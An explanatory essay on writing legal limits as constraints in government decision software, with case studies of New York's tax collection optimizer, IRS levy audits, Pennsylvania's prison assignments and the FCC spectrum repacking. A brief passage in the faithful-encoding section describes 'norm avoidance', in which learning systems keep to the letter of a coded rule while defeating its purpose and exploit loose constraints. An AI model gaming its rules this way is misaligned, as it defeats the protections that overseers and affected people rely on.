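# Writing Legal and Procedural Limits as Constraints in Government Decision Systems

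## What does it mean to write a legal limit as a constraint?

Government agencies use software to help decide whom to audit, which debts to collect, who receives a benefit and how much care a disabled person gets. The law restricts these decisions. A statute may let an agency seize money only after it has warned the debtor, and a constitution may forbid the agency to treat people differently because of their race. When software makes or recommends a decision, someone has to put these restrictions into a form that a computer can apply. One such form is a constraint, a condition that the system's decisions must satisfy even if the system then does worse at its main goal.

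The term "constraint" comes from mathematical optimization, the study of finding the best option under given conditions. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, trace the rise of optimization as a tool of government to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began to plan large operations on limited budgets, such as wood production and aircraft allocation. Constraints in these plans typically represented shortages of resources such as money or time. Modelers now also use constraints for ethical and social requirements, which Laufer and colleagues call "values-driven constraints". Legal limits on officials are constraints of this kind.

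### Objective, constraint and permitted set

An optimization problem starts from a list of decisions open to the decision-maker. The objective is the quantity to be made as large or as small as possible, such as tax collected. The constraints remove some decisions from the list. The remaining decisions form the permitted set, which mathematicians call the feasible set, and the program picks the one that scores best on the objective.

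An invented agency pays a housing benefit. Its records show 1,000 possible overpayments, and it wants to recover as much money as it can. In each case it can drop the matter, recover the money after giving the person 30 days' notice, or recover it at once. The statute requires the notice so that people can point out mistakes before they lose money. Giving notice costs the agency money because some people prove that they owe nothing, others spend the money in the meantime, and staff have to read the replies. A program with no constraint would recover at once wherever that brought in more. A constraint that requires notice removes this option in all 1,000 cases, so the permitted set in each case contains only two decisions, dropping the matter or recovering the money after notice.

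Laufer and colleagues stress that a constraint has a weakness: it gives no reason to prefer one permitted decision over another, and the best-scoring decision tends to "bump up against" the limit. In their example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats in a new tower includes the minimum to maximize profit. The invented agency would likewise give exactly 30 days, by the cheapest kind of letter that the code accepts. That is lawful if the legislature meant 30 days as a full statement of the duty. If it expected officials to allow more time to people in hospital, the program will not do so unless someone writes that in as well.

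It also matters which value becomes the objective and which becomes the constraint. A city can let private companies maximize profit on its buses, subject to a minimum level of service in poor districts, or it can run the buses itself and maximize service subject to a budget. Laufer and colleagues point out that both designs contain the same two values but can produce very different bus networks. The invented agency could have tried to decide as many cases correctly as its budget allowed. It chose instead to maximize the money it collects, so the law enters only as a set of limits on collection.

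### Three ways to write a limit

A hard constraint is the direct translation of "no recovery without notice":

maximize Σᵢ rᵢ(aᵢ) subject to vᵢ(aᵢ) = 0 for every case i

Here aᵢ is the action the program selects in case i, rᵢ(aᵢ) is the money the agency expects from that action, and Σᵢ sums over the 1,000 cases. The symbol vᵢ(aᵢ) equals 1 if the action takes money without notice and 0 if it does not. A single 1 violates the constraint in the second half of the line, however large the sum in the first half is.

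A penalty moves the limit into the objective and gives it a price, here $500:

maximize Σᵢ [rᵢ(aᵢ) − 500 · vᵢ(aᵢ)]

Suppose the agency expects to collect $700 from one debtor with notice and $850 without. After the $500 penalty, skipping notice scores only $350, so the program sends the letter. From another debtor, the agency expects $2,600 with notice and $3,800 without. Skipping notice now scores $3,300, so the program skips it, as it will whenever skipping gains more than $500. If that happens in 120 cases, 120 people lose a protection that the statute gave to everyone. Part of the gain from skipping comes from people who would have used the notice to prove that they owed nothing, so the program is most likely to skip notice when a letter would have saved an innocent person a large sum.

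The agency could raise the price. A price larger than the greatest gain in any of the 1,000 cases has the same effect as the hard constraint, but someone has to know that gain, and next year's files may contain a larger one. For limits that are matters of degree, the right price may not exist. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove this in *Position* with a small example. It minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. If a penalty c · sin x replaces the limit, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than it has to be. The agency faces a similar problem if the statute excuses notice in up to 50 urgent cases and skipping notice would gain $400 in each of 200 urgent cases. Any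 price under $400 leads the program to skip notice in all 200, and any price over $400 leads it to skip in none, so no price reliably stops it at 50.

Ramirez and colleagues also tried the two approaches on a machine-learning task in which a model's average predicted probability for one class had to reach at least 70 percent. They tested 20 penalty sizes spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average well below 70 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. They then tested a method that keeps the 70 percent requirement in the problem and adjusts its weight during training. With this method, 15 of 20 settings hit the target, with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

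Their point about accountability matters more for public law. A hard constraint sets an explicit level that an auditor or a court can compare with what the system did, and anyone who relaxes the constraint has to change that level. Because a penalty sets no such level, an engineer who lowers it from $500 to $300 weakens the statute's protection, but the change can look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties, rather than constraints, for preferences, such as a wish to send fewer letters, and for quantities with no clear threshold. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) draws a similar distinction in law between a sanction, which a person suffers for doing what is forbidden, and a price, which a person pays for doing what is permitted. The teaching site Living Economics explains that a sanction makes the cost jump at the edge of forbidden conduct; some people still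 treat sanctions as prices and discount them by the chance of being caught, but most will obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction. An optimizer has no such habit of obedience, so the $500 penalty works as a fee for skipping notice, whatever its designers call it.

The last form, the average constraint, sets a limit on many cases taken together. Suppose the agency is worried about taking money from people who never owed it, and caps such errors at 2 percent:

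maximize Σᵢ rᵢ(aᵢ) subject to (1/1000) Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ 0.02

The symbol wᵢ(aᵢ) equals 1 if the action takes money from someone who did not owe it, and 0 otherwise. Two percent of 1,000 is 20, so the agency can wrongly take money from 20 people and still satisfy the constraint. In practice it does not know beforehand who they are and has to work with probabilities, so 20 is only the expected number and the actual number may be higher. The risk also need not be spread evenly. If 900 people each face a 1 percent chance of a wrongful recovery and the other 100 each face an 11 percent chance, the expected total is 9 + 11 = 20, and the limit holds. The program will place the higher risk where it brings in the most money. This form is right for a law that sets a target for the agency's overall error rate, but not for one that gives each person a right not to pay what they do not owe, because a low average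 does not justify taking money wrongly from any one of them.

Many government tasks unfold in steps: a letter, a telephone call, a lien, a seizure. The standard model for optimizing such sequences under limits, the constrained Markov decision process, normally uses the average form. Leaving out the discount that many versions apply to later steps, it reads:

maximize E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

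At step t the case is in state sₜ (say, "letter sent, no reply") and the agency takes action aₜ. The reward r is the money that results, the cost c measures harm or violation, B is the total cost allowed, and E means the average over the ways events might turn out. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) compares this model, which limits the expected total cost, with a stricter one in which c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w must hold at every step, where w is the highest cost allowed at a single step. One of its examples is a robot that may let go of a glass only over a stable surface, however well it handled earlier glasses. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains that in the stricter model a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that, for robots and vehicles, meeting a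 budget in expectation guarantees nothing about an individual run.

An engineer can add the stricter test to an existing system. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) placed a filter between a driving program trained in simulation and the car it controlled. The filter allowed an action only if its estimated risk was below a threshold, and otherwise substituted a safer one. The average collision rate over four simulated driving tasks fell from 8.2 percent to 0.7 percent, with no change to the trained program.

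The legal counterpart of such a filter is the action rule, a yes-or-no test that removes an action from the options in a case before the system chooses. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes a rule that New York's tax department used to bar levies (orders to a bank or other third party to hand over a debtor's funds) unless the state already had a perfected warrant against the taxpayer. An action rule is a hard constraint applied to one action at a time, and it suits laws that prohibit officials from doing certain things to a given person.

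Tomashevskiy's proof of the guarantee assumes that the risk estimate is accurate and that an acceptable fallback always exists. Suppose every step the invented agency takes passes its own test, but the agency leaves a case until 25 days before a legal deadline for recovery. It no longer has time to give thirty days' notice, so its only lawful choice is to drop the case. If another provision requires the agency to recover every overpayment, the permitted set is empty.

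### Optimizers, scoring models and rule engines

Only some government software works as described so far. An optimizer compares the available decisions and selects the one that does best on an objective. A scoring model produces a number about a person or case, such as the estimated chance that a benefit claim contains an error, and an official or another program then acts on it. A rule engine applies coded if-then rules to the facts of a case ("if income exceeds the limit, refuse") and has no objective. Most scandals over automated government decisions arose from scoring models and rule engines.

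Errors in rule engines and statistical models still matter for optimizers, because an optimizer usually contains both. In New York's system, statistical models estimated what each action would bring in, a rule engine determined which actions the law and department policy allowed in each case, and the optimizer chose among those. A programmer who misreads a statute makes the same mistake whether the resulting code refuses a claim directly or marks refusal as an allowed action for an optimizer. A biased score likewise does harm whether it is used as a threshold for investigation or as an input to the objective.

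The comparison between rule engines and optimizers is limited because a faulty rule affects them differently. In a rule engine, the error affects whoever fits the rule. An optimizer searches for the highest-scoring option, so if the error makes a high-scoring option available, the optimizer will select it as often as it can. A scandal involving a rule engine is therefore good evidence of how errors arise when law is translated into code, but poor evidence of how an optimizer would behave after such an error.

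### Rules, standards and discretion

Legal rules are easier to translate into constraints than standards are. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule, such as "within 30 days", its content before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard, such as "all reasonable efforts", requires in a particular case afterwards. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A tax code with a hundred exceptions still consists of rules if someone wrote the exceptions down beforehand. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), makes the same separation.

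A programmer can code a long, complex rule with a hundred exceptions, given time and care. A standard is a deeper obstacle because a computer needs its content before the case arrives. If the statute tells the agency to make "all reasonable efforts" to reach a debtor, the code has to specify something like "two letters and one telephone call", and whoever picks those numbers has replaced a standard with a rule.

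Discretion is the power to choose among lawful outcomes after considering the individual case. The invented statute might say that the agency "may" waive a debt that would cause hardship. Waiving and collecting are then both lawful, so a constraint cannot determine which to choose. A program that maximizes money will always collect. One common remedy is an override, which lets a human official replace the system's result. Legislatures sometimes grant discretion in very broad terms. The US Census Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to conduct the census "in such form and content as he may determine", as quoted in Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

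Due process is the procedure that the state owes a person before or after an adverse decision, such as notice, reasons and a hearing. How much process a person can demand depends on the decision, and courts have tests to determine it. The agency's 30-day letter is a simple example of due process, and it can be written in code because it can be reduced to an event and a date.

### Faithful encoding

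Code is too loose if it allows a decision that the law does not allow in a given case, and too tight if it blocks one that the law does allow. A single constraint can be both. For example, an agency's programmers might write the notice requirement for recovering an overpayment as "the file shows a letter dated at least 30 days ago". This is too loose because it accepts a letter sent to an address that the agency knows is out of date, which would not count as notice under the law. It is also too tight because it blocks recovery from someone who has come to the office, admitted the overpayment and validly agreed to repay it that afternoon.

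An optimizer makes a loose constraint worse. People who never receive the letter never contest the debt, so the agency's data will show that old addresses bring in more money, and the program will favor them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for learning systems that keep to the letter of a coded norm but defeat its purpose. It argues that designers fail to prevent this because it is hard to predict from an abstract, formally written norm which concrete behavior will turn out to be optimal. Engineers may also loosen constraints deliberately. Laufer and colleagues describe relaxation, a routine technique in which engineers replace a problem with an easier one that permits every solution the original did and possibly others. If the program picks one of those others and nobody checks it against the original limits, the agency acts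 on a decision that its own constraints had excluded.

A system that is too restrictive attracts less notice than one that is too permissive. The cause can be a constraint that bars too much or a list of options that leaves something out. If the programmers never included "waive for hardship" among the agency's actions, no waiver will occur, even though no constraint forbids one. The person concerned receives an ordinary demand for payment and may never learn that another outcome was possible.

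Even an exact match between P and L would not make every decision lawful, because courts also look at how an official reached it. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying the Department of Justice had requested the question. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that reinstating the question violated neither the Constitution's enumeration clause nor the Census Act, so the Secretary could lawfully choose to ask it. The Court still upheld sending the matter back to the department, because the evidence did not match his explanation. *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, by Totenberg and Wang, quotes the majority's objection to "the disconnect between the decision made and the explanation given".

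A permitted set can't capture that defect because it classifies decisions without recording the reasons for them. Suppose the invented agency recovers $2,000 from a woman who does owe it, after proper notice, and its letter says it selected her case because of the size of the debt. If the program actually selected her because people in her district rarely appeal, the decision satisfies every constraint even though the stated reason is false. Faithful encoding therefore requires code that is neither too loose nor too tight and that also follows the law on how officials reach a decision.

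## Have government optimizers obeyed legal limits written this way?

In December 2009, New York State's tax department began using a constrained Markov decision process to choose its next step against people who owed it taxes. The system could recommend a levy only where coded rules allowed one, so it stayed within its written limits by design. The published results cover revenue and the number of enforcement actions, but not whether the written limits matched the law. A federal audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives some idea of how often a similar coded limit fails. Pennsylvania's prison department instead used an optimizer that could violate most of its requirements but incurred a penalty for doing so.

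### New York's collection system

The department collected more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes and had over a million debtors. State law required it to file a tax warrant, which is a lien against the debtor, before it could levy a bank account, garnish wages or seize other property. Miller and colleagues describe the older process as a fixed path in which call-center staff telephoned every debtor first, filed a warrant if that failed, and then levied or garnished wherever they could find an account or an employer. A company with a long record of prompt payment went through the same steps as a chronic delinquent. The process was crude, but it kept to the legal order because every case passed through the warrant stage before the levy stage. An optimizer may pick any action at any time, so programmers have to encode that order explicitly.

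The department opened talks with IBM in 2005, and together they built the Case Identification and Selection System. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the technical design and gives the cost as about $5 million of IBM research and about $4 million from the department.

The system defined each taxpayer's state by about 200 features, such as the total balance owed, the tax paid last year, the number of bankruptcy filings and the days since the last warrant. The designers made the system sort cases first by which office held them and whether a warrant existed, so "in the call center without a warrant" and "in the call center with a warrant" were separate states from the outset.

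Department staff wrote about 300 business and legal rules, and a rule engine applied them to each case to mark every possible action as allowed or not. Rule 2601 disallowed a levy unless the taxpayer had at least one perfected warrant, meaning one with its legal formalities complete. Other rules barred letters to an invalid address, contact with someone who had no open, mature assessment, and mail to someone with an active promise to pay within 30 days. The published samples do not separate legal rules from department policy.

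A learning step then estimated what each action would bring in over the long run. It started from Bellman's equation, a standard formula that values an action as the money it brings in now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Abe and colleagues used a constrained version:

Vₖ(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ · Vₖ₋₁(s′, πₖ(s′))]

Here V is the long-run value of taking action a toward a taxpayer in state s, R is the money expected immediately, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later money count for less. The program repeats the calculation in rounds, numbered by k, and in the first round V equals R. The policy πₖ assigns actions to states. In the ordinary equation, the policy picks the best action for each taxpayer separately. In the constrained one, the program picks, from the policies that respect the action rules and the available staff hours,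 the one that does best across the whole population.

In an invented example, a telephone call to a debtor would bring in $400 and close the case, while a warrant would bring in only $50 at first but allow a levy worth $1,500 in the next period. In the first round, the program counts only immediate money, so the call looks better. In the second round, with γ at 0.9, the warrant is worth 50 + 0.9 × 1,500 = $1,400. If staff have time to levy only half of the warranted cases and the others pay nothing, the warrant's value drops to 50 + 0.9 × 750 = $725. The ordinary equation would still give $1,400, because it assumes that the best later action is always available.

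With 200 features the program could not calculate a value for every possible state, so a statistical model grouped taxpayers into segments that responded to actions in a similar way. A linear program, an optimization problem in which every formula is a weighted sum, then decided how many actions of each kind to give each segment. Slightly simplified, it reads:

maximize Σₓ Σₐ R(x, a) · M(x, a)

subject to Σₓ Σₐ C(x, a) · M(x, a) ≤ B, and Σₐ M(x, a) = N(x) for every segment x

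M(x, a) is the number of times the department takes action a in segment x, and R(x, a) is now the estimated long-run gain from taking that action once. C is the staff time each action needs, B is the time available, and N(x) is the number of cases in the segment. The second condition gives every case exactly one action, and "take no action" counts as an action.

In practice each office had its own limit on staff hours. A telephone call took 0.14 hours, a levy 0.09 and a field visit 0.625. In one example the call center had 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 calls if its staff did nothing else. The designers split the segments into smaller groups whose members all had the same legal flags, so the program could rule out a forbidden action for a whole group at once.

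Every week the system reviewed taxpayers who had a new event on file or were due for their next review. Another module reconciled the results for related taxpayers, for example so that they were not sent to different offices. The system handled more than 30,000 automated collection actions a week and passed more than 8,000 pieces of work to staff. A project team of 5 to 15 people validated the rules and the allocations.

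### Why a warrant requirement suits the method

The limit on staff hours applied to the caseload as a whole, so the optimizer could offset a long field visit to one debtor by sending another a letter, which took less time. The legal limit in Rule 2601 was an action rule and applied to each taxpayer separately.

Abe and colleagues also departed from the standard constrained Markov decision process, which usually limits averages, because they wanted resource limits that held at every point in time. They did not write the legal rules as either kind of limit. New York's experience is therefore evidence about action rules, and it provides little evidence about whether average constraints can express law.

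A requirement that one step must come before another fits this design well. The state already records whether the earlier step has happened, so checking the requirement is a simple lookup. Taking the earlier step moves the case into a state where the later step is allowed, and the equation includes the value of the later step when it values the earlier one. The requirement causes some delay, which the optimizer can account for in its plan.

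One segment in the published output shows this. It contained call-center cases with no warrant in which the department knew of at least one financial source it could levy. The program assigned warrants to 5,103 of these cases and no action to 152. Abe and colleagues take this as a sign that the look-ahead was working, because the program was recommending warrants based on information that matters for a levy. It also means that the program treated the warrant as the first step of a levy. That is lawful if the statute governs only the order of events. But if the legislature wanted an official to pause at the warrant stage and consider whether to go further, a rule about order does not ensure that they do.

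Rule 2601 may also have been too loose. As printed, it checks whether the taxpayer has at least one perfected warrant, but a taxpayer can owe several debts, some not yet under warrant. The department evidently dealt with such taxpayers, because the system's features included the sum of assessments "available to warrant". If someone had a warrant for a 2006 debt but none for a new debt from 2008, the printed rule would allow a levy. Whether that levy could take money for the 2008 debt would depend on other rules or a later check.

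### What the results measured

Miller and colleagues report that collections rose by $83 million, or 8 percent, from 2009 to 2010, compared with the department's usual growth of 2 to 4 percent a year. They credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase, and expected it to bring in $120 million to $150 million over three years. The original target was $99 million, according to INFORMS's *Tax Collection Optimization for the State of New York* (2011).

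The department filed 9 percent fewer warrants and collected 22 percent more from each. It served 3 percent fewer levies and collected 11 percent more from each. In a short 2011 paper with the same title as their first, Abe, Melville and colleagues estimate that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. The warrant figures imply that total revenue from warrants rose by about 11 percent. If the department had only dropped its least promising cases, that total would have fallen, so the increase suggests that the department chose its targets better or that debtors had become easier to collect from.

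The study cannot separate those explanations because it compares one year with the next, without a control group. Staff of the department and of IBM wrote up most of it. They report that a new program in 2009 matched bank accounts against lists of debtors and found many new accounts to levy, which made that year hard to beat. The call center was short of staff until October 2010, and the department feared that the recession would reduce payments. It had forecast growth of only 3 percent. These points make the 8 percent more impressive, but a recovering economy or further bank matches could also have raised it. The department could have separated the explanations by leaving a random group of cases on the old path for a year.

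Abe and colleagues had earlier tested the method on the department's historical records. They weighted each past result by how much more or less often the new policy would have chosen the action that led to it. The new policy clearly beat the old one on that measure. The test depends on a good estimate of how staff had chosen actions, which the researchers had to infer from the same records.

Miller and colleagues do not report how many levies were unlawful, how often a flag was wrong, or whether lawyers compared the 300 rules with the statutes. Debtors as a group benefit from fewer levies, but some of the remaining levies could still have been unlawful.

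The published results end after the first full year, and the design described here is from that period. The New York State Comptroller's *State Audits by Agency or Authority* lists an August 2021 audit of the department's efforts to collect delinquent taxes and a March 2023 follow-up. The department also used the system's name for a tool that picks tax returns to audit. Carzo and Dence (2019), in *Using Data in Audit Operations*, say that tool combines business rules and predictive models.

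### An audit of a similar limit at the IRS

Federal law requires the IRS to tell a taxpayer about the right to a hearing before its first levy for a given tax period, normally at least 30 days ahead. The IRS must also hold off on the levy while a requested hearing is pending. The software that IRS field officers use for levies has an action rule that stops it from producing a levy if the file shows no notice, or one less than 30 days old. The system is a rule engine, and a human officer requests each levy. It is relevant here because the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent body, checks the results against the law every year.

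TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Review of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) covers 46,182 taxpayers whom field officers levied through the software between July 2023 and June 2024. More than 99 percent of the levies were proper, but TIGTA found 357 violations affecting 354 taxpayers, about 0.8 percent of the total. The unlawful levies brought in money in 42 of these cases, for a total of more than $900,000.

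In 43 of the violations, the taxpayer had received no notice of the right to a hearing, and in 106 the notice came too late. The action rule is meant to block these levies, so either its test or the records it tested must have been wrong. In another 112 cases, the IRS had assessed additional tax for the same period and had not sent the new notice that the law then requires. The printed version of New York's Rule 2601 leaves the same kind of gap, where a step taken for an old debt appears to cover a new one.

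The last 96 levies went out while a hearing was pending. A programming fault caused 23 of them, and better code would have prevented those. The other 73 came from officers' errors in handling mailed or faxed hearing requests that taxpayers had made on time. IRS procedure gives an officer up to ten days to record a request, and until then, a test for a pending hearing in the file will not find one.

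An error rate below 1 percent is low, and TIGTA considers the risk higher for levies that officers prepare by hand. The figure does not apply directly to an optimizer, because an optimizer would use a gap in its notice rule wherever doing so improved its results. New York's system may have done better or worse than the IRS, and only a similar case-by-case audit could show which.

### Pennsylvania's prison assignments

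Pennsylvania's Department of Corrections had 25 prisons and received about 10,000 requests a year for a first assignment. Staff placed prisoners one at a time until September 2016, when the department began using an optimizer from Lehigh University daily. It places a batch of prisoners at once and schedules the treatment programs they must finish before parole. *The Inmate Assignment and Scheduling Problem and Its Application* (Shahabsafa, Terlaky and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that makes a few requirements absolute and penalizes violations of the rest.

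The absolute ones include separations. Some prisoners must stay away from certain staff or from each other, usually because of an earlier conflict. If xᵢⱼ equals 1 when prisoner i goes to prison j and 0 otherwise, the two conditions are:

xᵢⱼ = 0 for every prison j that is closed to prisoner i

xₐⱼ + x_bⱼ ≤ 1 for every prison j and every pair a, b who must stay apart

Both are hard constraints.

The program can break other requirements, including some that the paper introduces with the word "must". High-risk prisoners, mentally unstable prisoners, young adults and people serving life sentences must each go to a prison on a set list, but a placement outside the list only adds a penalty to the total that the program tries to minimize. An earlier version of *The Inmate Assignment and Scheduling Problem and its Application* (Shahabsafa, Terlaky and colleagues, 2017) also includes a match between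 the prisoner's sex and the prison's among these factors. Long waits for treatment, overcrowding and distance from home carry penalties too.

The designers chose this form because beds and program places were scarce and the rules often conflicted. They call the problem "inherently infeasible", meaning that no assignment of a whole batch could satisfy every requirement. Pennsylvania had to place every prisoner somewhere, whereas New York's program could always take no action against a taxpayer. If all of Pennsylvania's requirements had been hard constraints, often no assignment would have been allowed and the program would have returned no answer.

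To prioritize the important requirements, the designers made the penalties differ by orders of magnitude, with the listed prisons first, waiting times second and distance from home near the bottom. This makes violations of the top requirements rare but still possible. For example, if placing a mentally unstable prisoner outside the list carries a penalty of 1,000 points and each day of waiting adds 10, the optimizer would choose the bad placement if it freed program places that saved other prisoners more than 100 days of waiting in total. A larger batch gives more chances for small gains to add up in this way.

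Shahabsafa and colleagues do not report how often the program made such placements. They say the model accounts for "all legal restrictions and best practice constraints" but do not identify which factors are legal restrictions, so it is hard to tell whether a penalized placement would have been unlawful or only undesirable. Staff made the final decisions, and in the first days of January 2017 they accepted the program's recommendation for 211 of 234 prisoners. They sent another 15 to a prison that ranked high on a separate list for that individual, and the remaining 8 elsewhere because of data errors or special circumstances.

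Reported savings in the first year were $2.96 million. About $1 million of that came from shorter waits for treatment among prisoners close to their minimum release date, which fell from an average of 143 days to 89. Nearly half of the total, $1.4 million, came from a drop in assaults, and that figure is uncertain. Prisons recorded 95 fewer assaults in the first seven months of 2017 than in the same months of 2016. The researchers projected the drop to a full year, took the department's estimate that the optimizer had caused between 10 and 15 percent of it, and multiplied the resulting 20 assaults by $70,000 each. As in New York, there was no control group.

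The approach has since spread. *Productivity Enhancement in Population Management* (Shahabsafa and Sharma, 2022) lists projects in Pennsylvania, Georgia and Tennessee by Optamo, a company that grew out of the Lehigh work.

### What the limits that held have in common

The limits that these agencies made absolute all have clear yes-or-no tests, such as whether a warrant exists or whether a notice is 30 days old. An official may disagree with such a limit but will rarely be unsure what it means. The computer can also test each limit on facts that the agency already records. This works well when the records are good, but poor records account for many of the IRS failures. Each limit also applies to a particular action toward a particular person. Even Pennsylvania's rule for pairs concerns two named prisoners and one prison.

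New York's collection division also had a duty that lacked these features. Miller and colleagues describe its mission as respecting citizens' rights by taking "actions commensurate with each debtor's situation". No field in a tax file shows whether a levy is commensurate. The system pursued this aim by estimating what would work on each debtor, which favored a mild step where one would collect more. If a levy would be profitable for the state but ruinous for the debtor's family, the debtor is protected only if one of the 300 rules covers the case. Officials can replace a vague duty with numbers before the program runs, as they did for the federal spectrum auction, but the program will then follow only those numbers.

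## How is a vague statutory standard turned into numbers?

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to move part of the airwaves from television to mobile internet. Many television stations would have to change channels, and the law required the FCC to "make all reasonable efforts to preserve" each station's coverage area and the population it served. Software cannot test whether an effort is reasonable, so the FCC used a condition that software could check. No new channel assignment could cause another station to lose more than 0.5 percent of its viewers. The national system for allocating donated lungs handles a similar problem differently, by turning the several goals set by federal rules into points in a single score.

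The FCC's auction combined a reverse auction, in which stations offered to give up their channels for money, with a forward auction, in which mobile companies bid for the freed frequencies. The FCC also "repacked" the remaining stations into fewer channels. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) report in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* that the auction cleared 14 channels and raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. A station that refused to sell could still be moved to a different channel, so the duty to preserve service mattered most to owners who did not want to sell.

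### From "all reasonable efforts" to 0.5 percent

The FCC first had to decide what to measure. The statute referred to Bulletin 69, an engineering document on how to predict television reception. In *Expanding the Economic and Innovation Opportunities of Spectrum Through Incentive Auctions*, a September 2014 ruling, the FCC defined a station's coverage area as the area where its signal should be strong enough to watch. The population served is the people in that area whose reception is not spoiled by another station. The bulletin's method divides the area into two-kilometer cells and predicts the signal and interference in each.

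The FCC then had to choose between preserving a station's total number of viewers and protecting the specific viewers it already had. A station that loses 10,000 viewers in the north and gains 10,000 in the south serves as many people as before. The FCC decided to protect the specific viewers who could receive a station on February 22, 2012, the day the law took effect, so new viewers cannot make up for lost ones.

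The 0.5 percent figure came from an existing rule. The FCC already accepted an application for a new or modified station if the additional interference would affect no more than 0.5 percent of another station's population. It treated a loss that small as no loss, because 0.5 percent rounds to zero in whole percentages. The FCC argued that Congress had legislated with this rule in force and presumably knew of it. That is a fair argument for the number, but the old rule dealt with one application at a time. Repacking moved many stations at once, so a station could gain several new sources of interference.

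The FCC was inconsistent about whether a loss of exactly 0.5 percent was allowed. Its main order, issued in June 2014, barred assignments that would make a station lose "more than 0.5 percent" of its population, while the September ruling described the barred assignments as those affecting "0.5 percent or more". A programmer has to choose one. The choice hardly mattered here, because a predicted loss will almost never equal exactly 0.5 percent. It would change the outcome of real cases if the limit were counted in whole days or whole dollars, because some cases would fall exactly on the limit.

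The FCC also had to decide how much weight to give the duty relative to the rest of the statute. It read the law as requiring all reasonable efforts to preserve service "without sacrificing the goal" of freeing spectrum through the market. The auction's success therefore became part of the test of what was reasonable, and most of the later disputes centered on that reading.

### Constraint files and feasibility checks

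Before the auction, FCC staff worked out which channel assignments would break the limit. They produced two files for each station. The "domain" file listed the channels the station could use, given fixed obstacles such as treaties with Canada and Mexico. The "interference-paired" file listed the other stations that could not share its channel or use a nearby one.

Schwartz (2018) formalizes the resulting conditions in *The Broadcaster-Repacking Problem*. Each station receives one channel from its domain, and no two stations may occupy a forbidden combination of channels. These are hard constraints, like those that kept two prisoners apart in Pennsylvania, but there were far more of them. Newman and colleagues count 2,990 American and Canadian stations and 2,575,466 interference constraints.

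The interference files contain no percentages. A forbidden pair looks the same whether a station would lose 0.6 percent of its viewers or 60 percent, and an allowed pair looks the same whether the loss is zero or 0.49 percent. Each test was therefore a simple lookup, but nobody could calculate a station's total loss from these files alone.

The auction used the files to set prices. Suppose the FCC has offered a station $10 million for its channel and wants to offer less. The owner may refuse the lower price and stay on the air, so the FCC first needs to know that a channel will be available. The software looks for an arrangement that fits this station and every station that has already left the bidding. If it finds one, the price drops and the owner decides again. Otherwise, the price freezes, and the FCC buys the station at that price if the auction closes at that stage. The legal limit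 on interference therefore affected how much owners were paid as well as which channels stations used.

Schwartz proves that the repacking problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the FCC allowed one minute for each check and wanted most to finish within a second. Standard solvers ran out of time too often, and without more advanced techniques the FCC would have needed a different kind of auction. Newman and colleagues built a solver for repacking that ran eight algorithms in parallel and reused the answers to related problems. In their simulated auctions, it solved more than 95 percent of the problems within the time allowed.

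If the solver ran out of time, the auction treated the station as one that did not fit. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains that the FCC might then buy a station it did not need or pay too much for one. It would not put two stations on a forbidden combination of channels. Solver failures could therefore only make the system stricter than the channel rules required. The IRS levy software had the opposite default, letting a levy go ahead if the taxpayer's hearing request had not yet reached the file.

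### The cap that the FCC refused

Limiting the interference between each pair of stations does not limit the total interference a station receives. Suppose a station has 1,000,000 viewers and seven new neighbors, each of which spoils reception for a different 4,000 people. Each neighbor passes the test because it causes a loss of only 0.4 percent, but together they cause the station to lose 28,000 viewers, or 2.8 percent. The same test would reject a single neighbor that caused another station of this size to lose 6,000 viewers, even if that station had no other interference. If the aim is to preserve each station's audience, the limit is too loose for the first station and too strict for the second.

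The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade group, asked the FCC to cap total new interference at 1 percent for each station. The FCC refused in October 2014, in an order also titled *Expanding the Economic and Innovation Opportunities of Spectrum through Incentive Auctions* (2014). It argued that the cap was unnecessary and that checking it would slow the auction.

The evidence that it was unnecessary came from simulations described in the FCC's *Incentive Auction Task Force Releases Updated Constraint File Data Using Actual Channels* (2014). Staff generated 100 national channel plans that obeyed the pairwise limit, varying how much spectrum the auction cleared and which stations sold. They then used the detailed reception data to calculate the total new interference for each station. About 88 percent of stations received well under 0.5 percent, about 1 percent received between 1 and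 2 percent, and none reached 2 percent. The average was below 0.2 percent.

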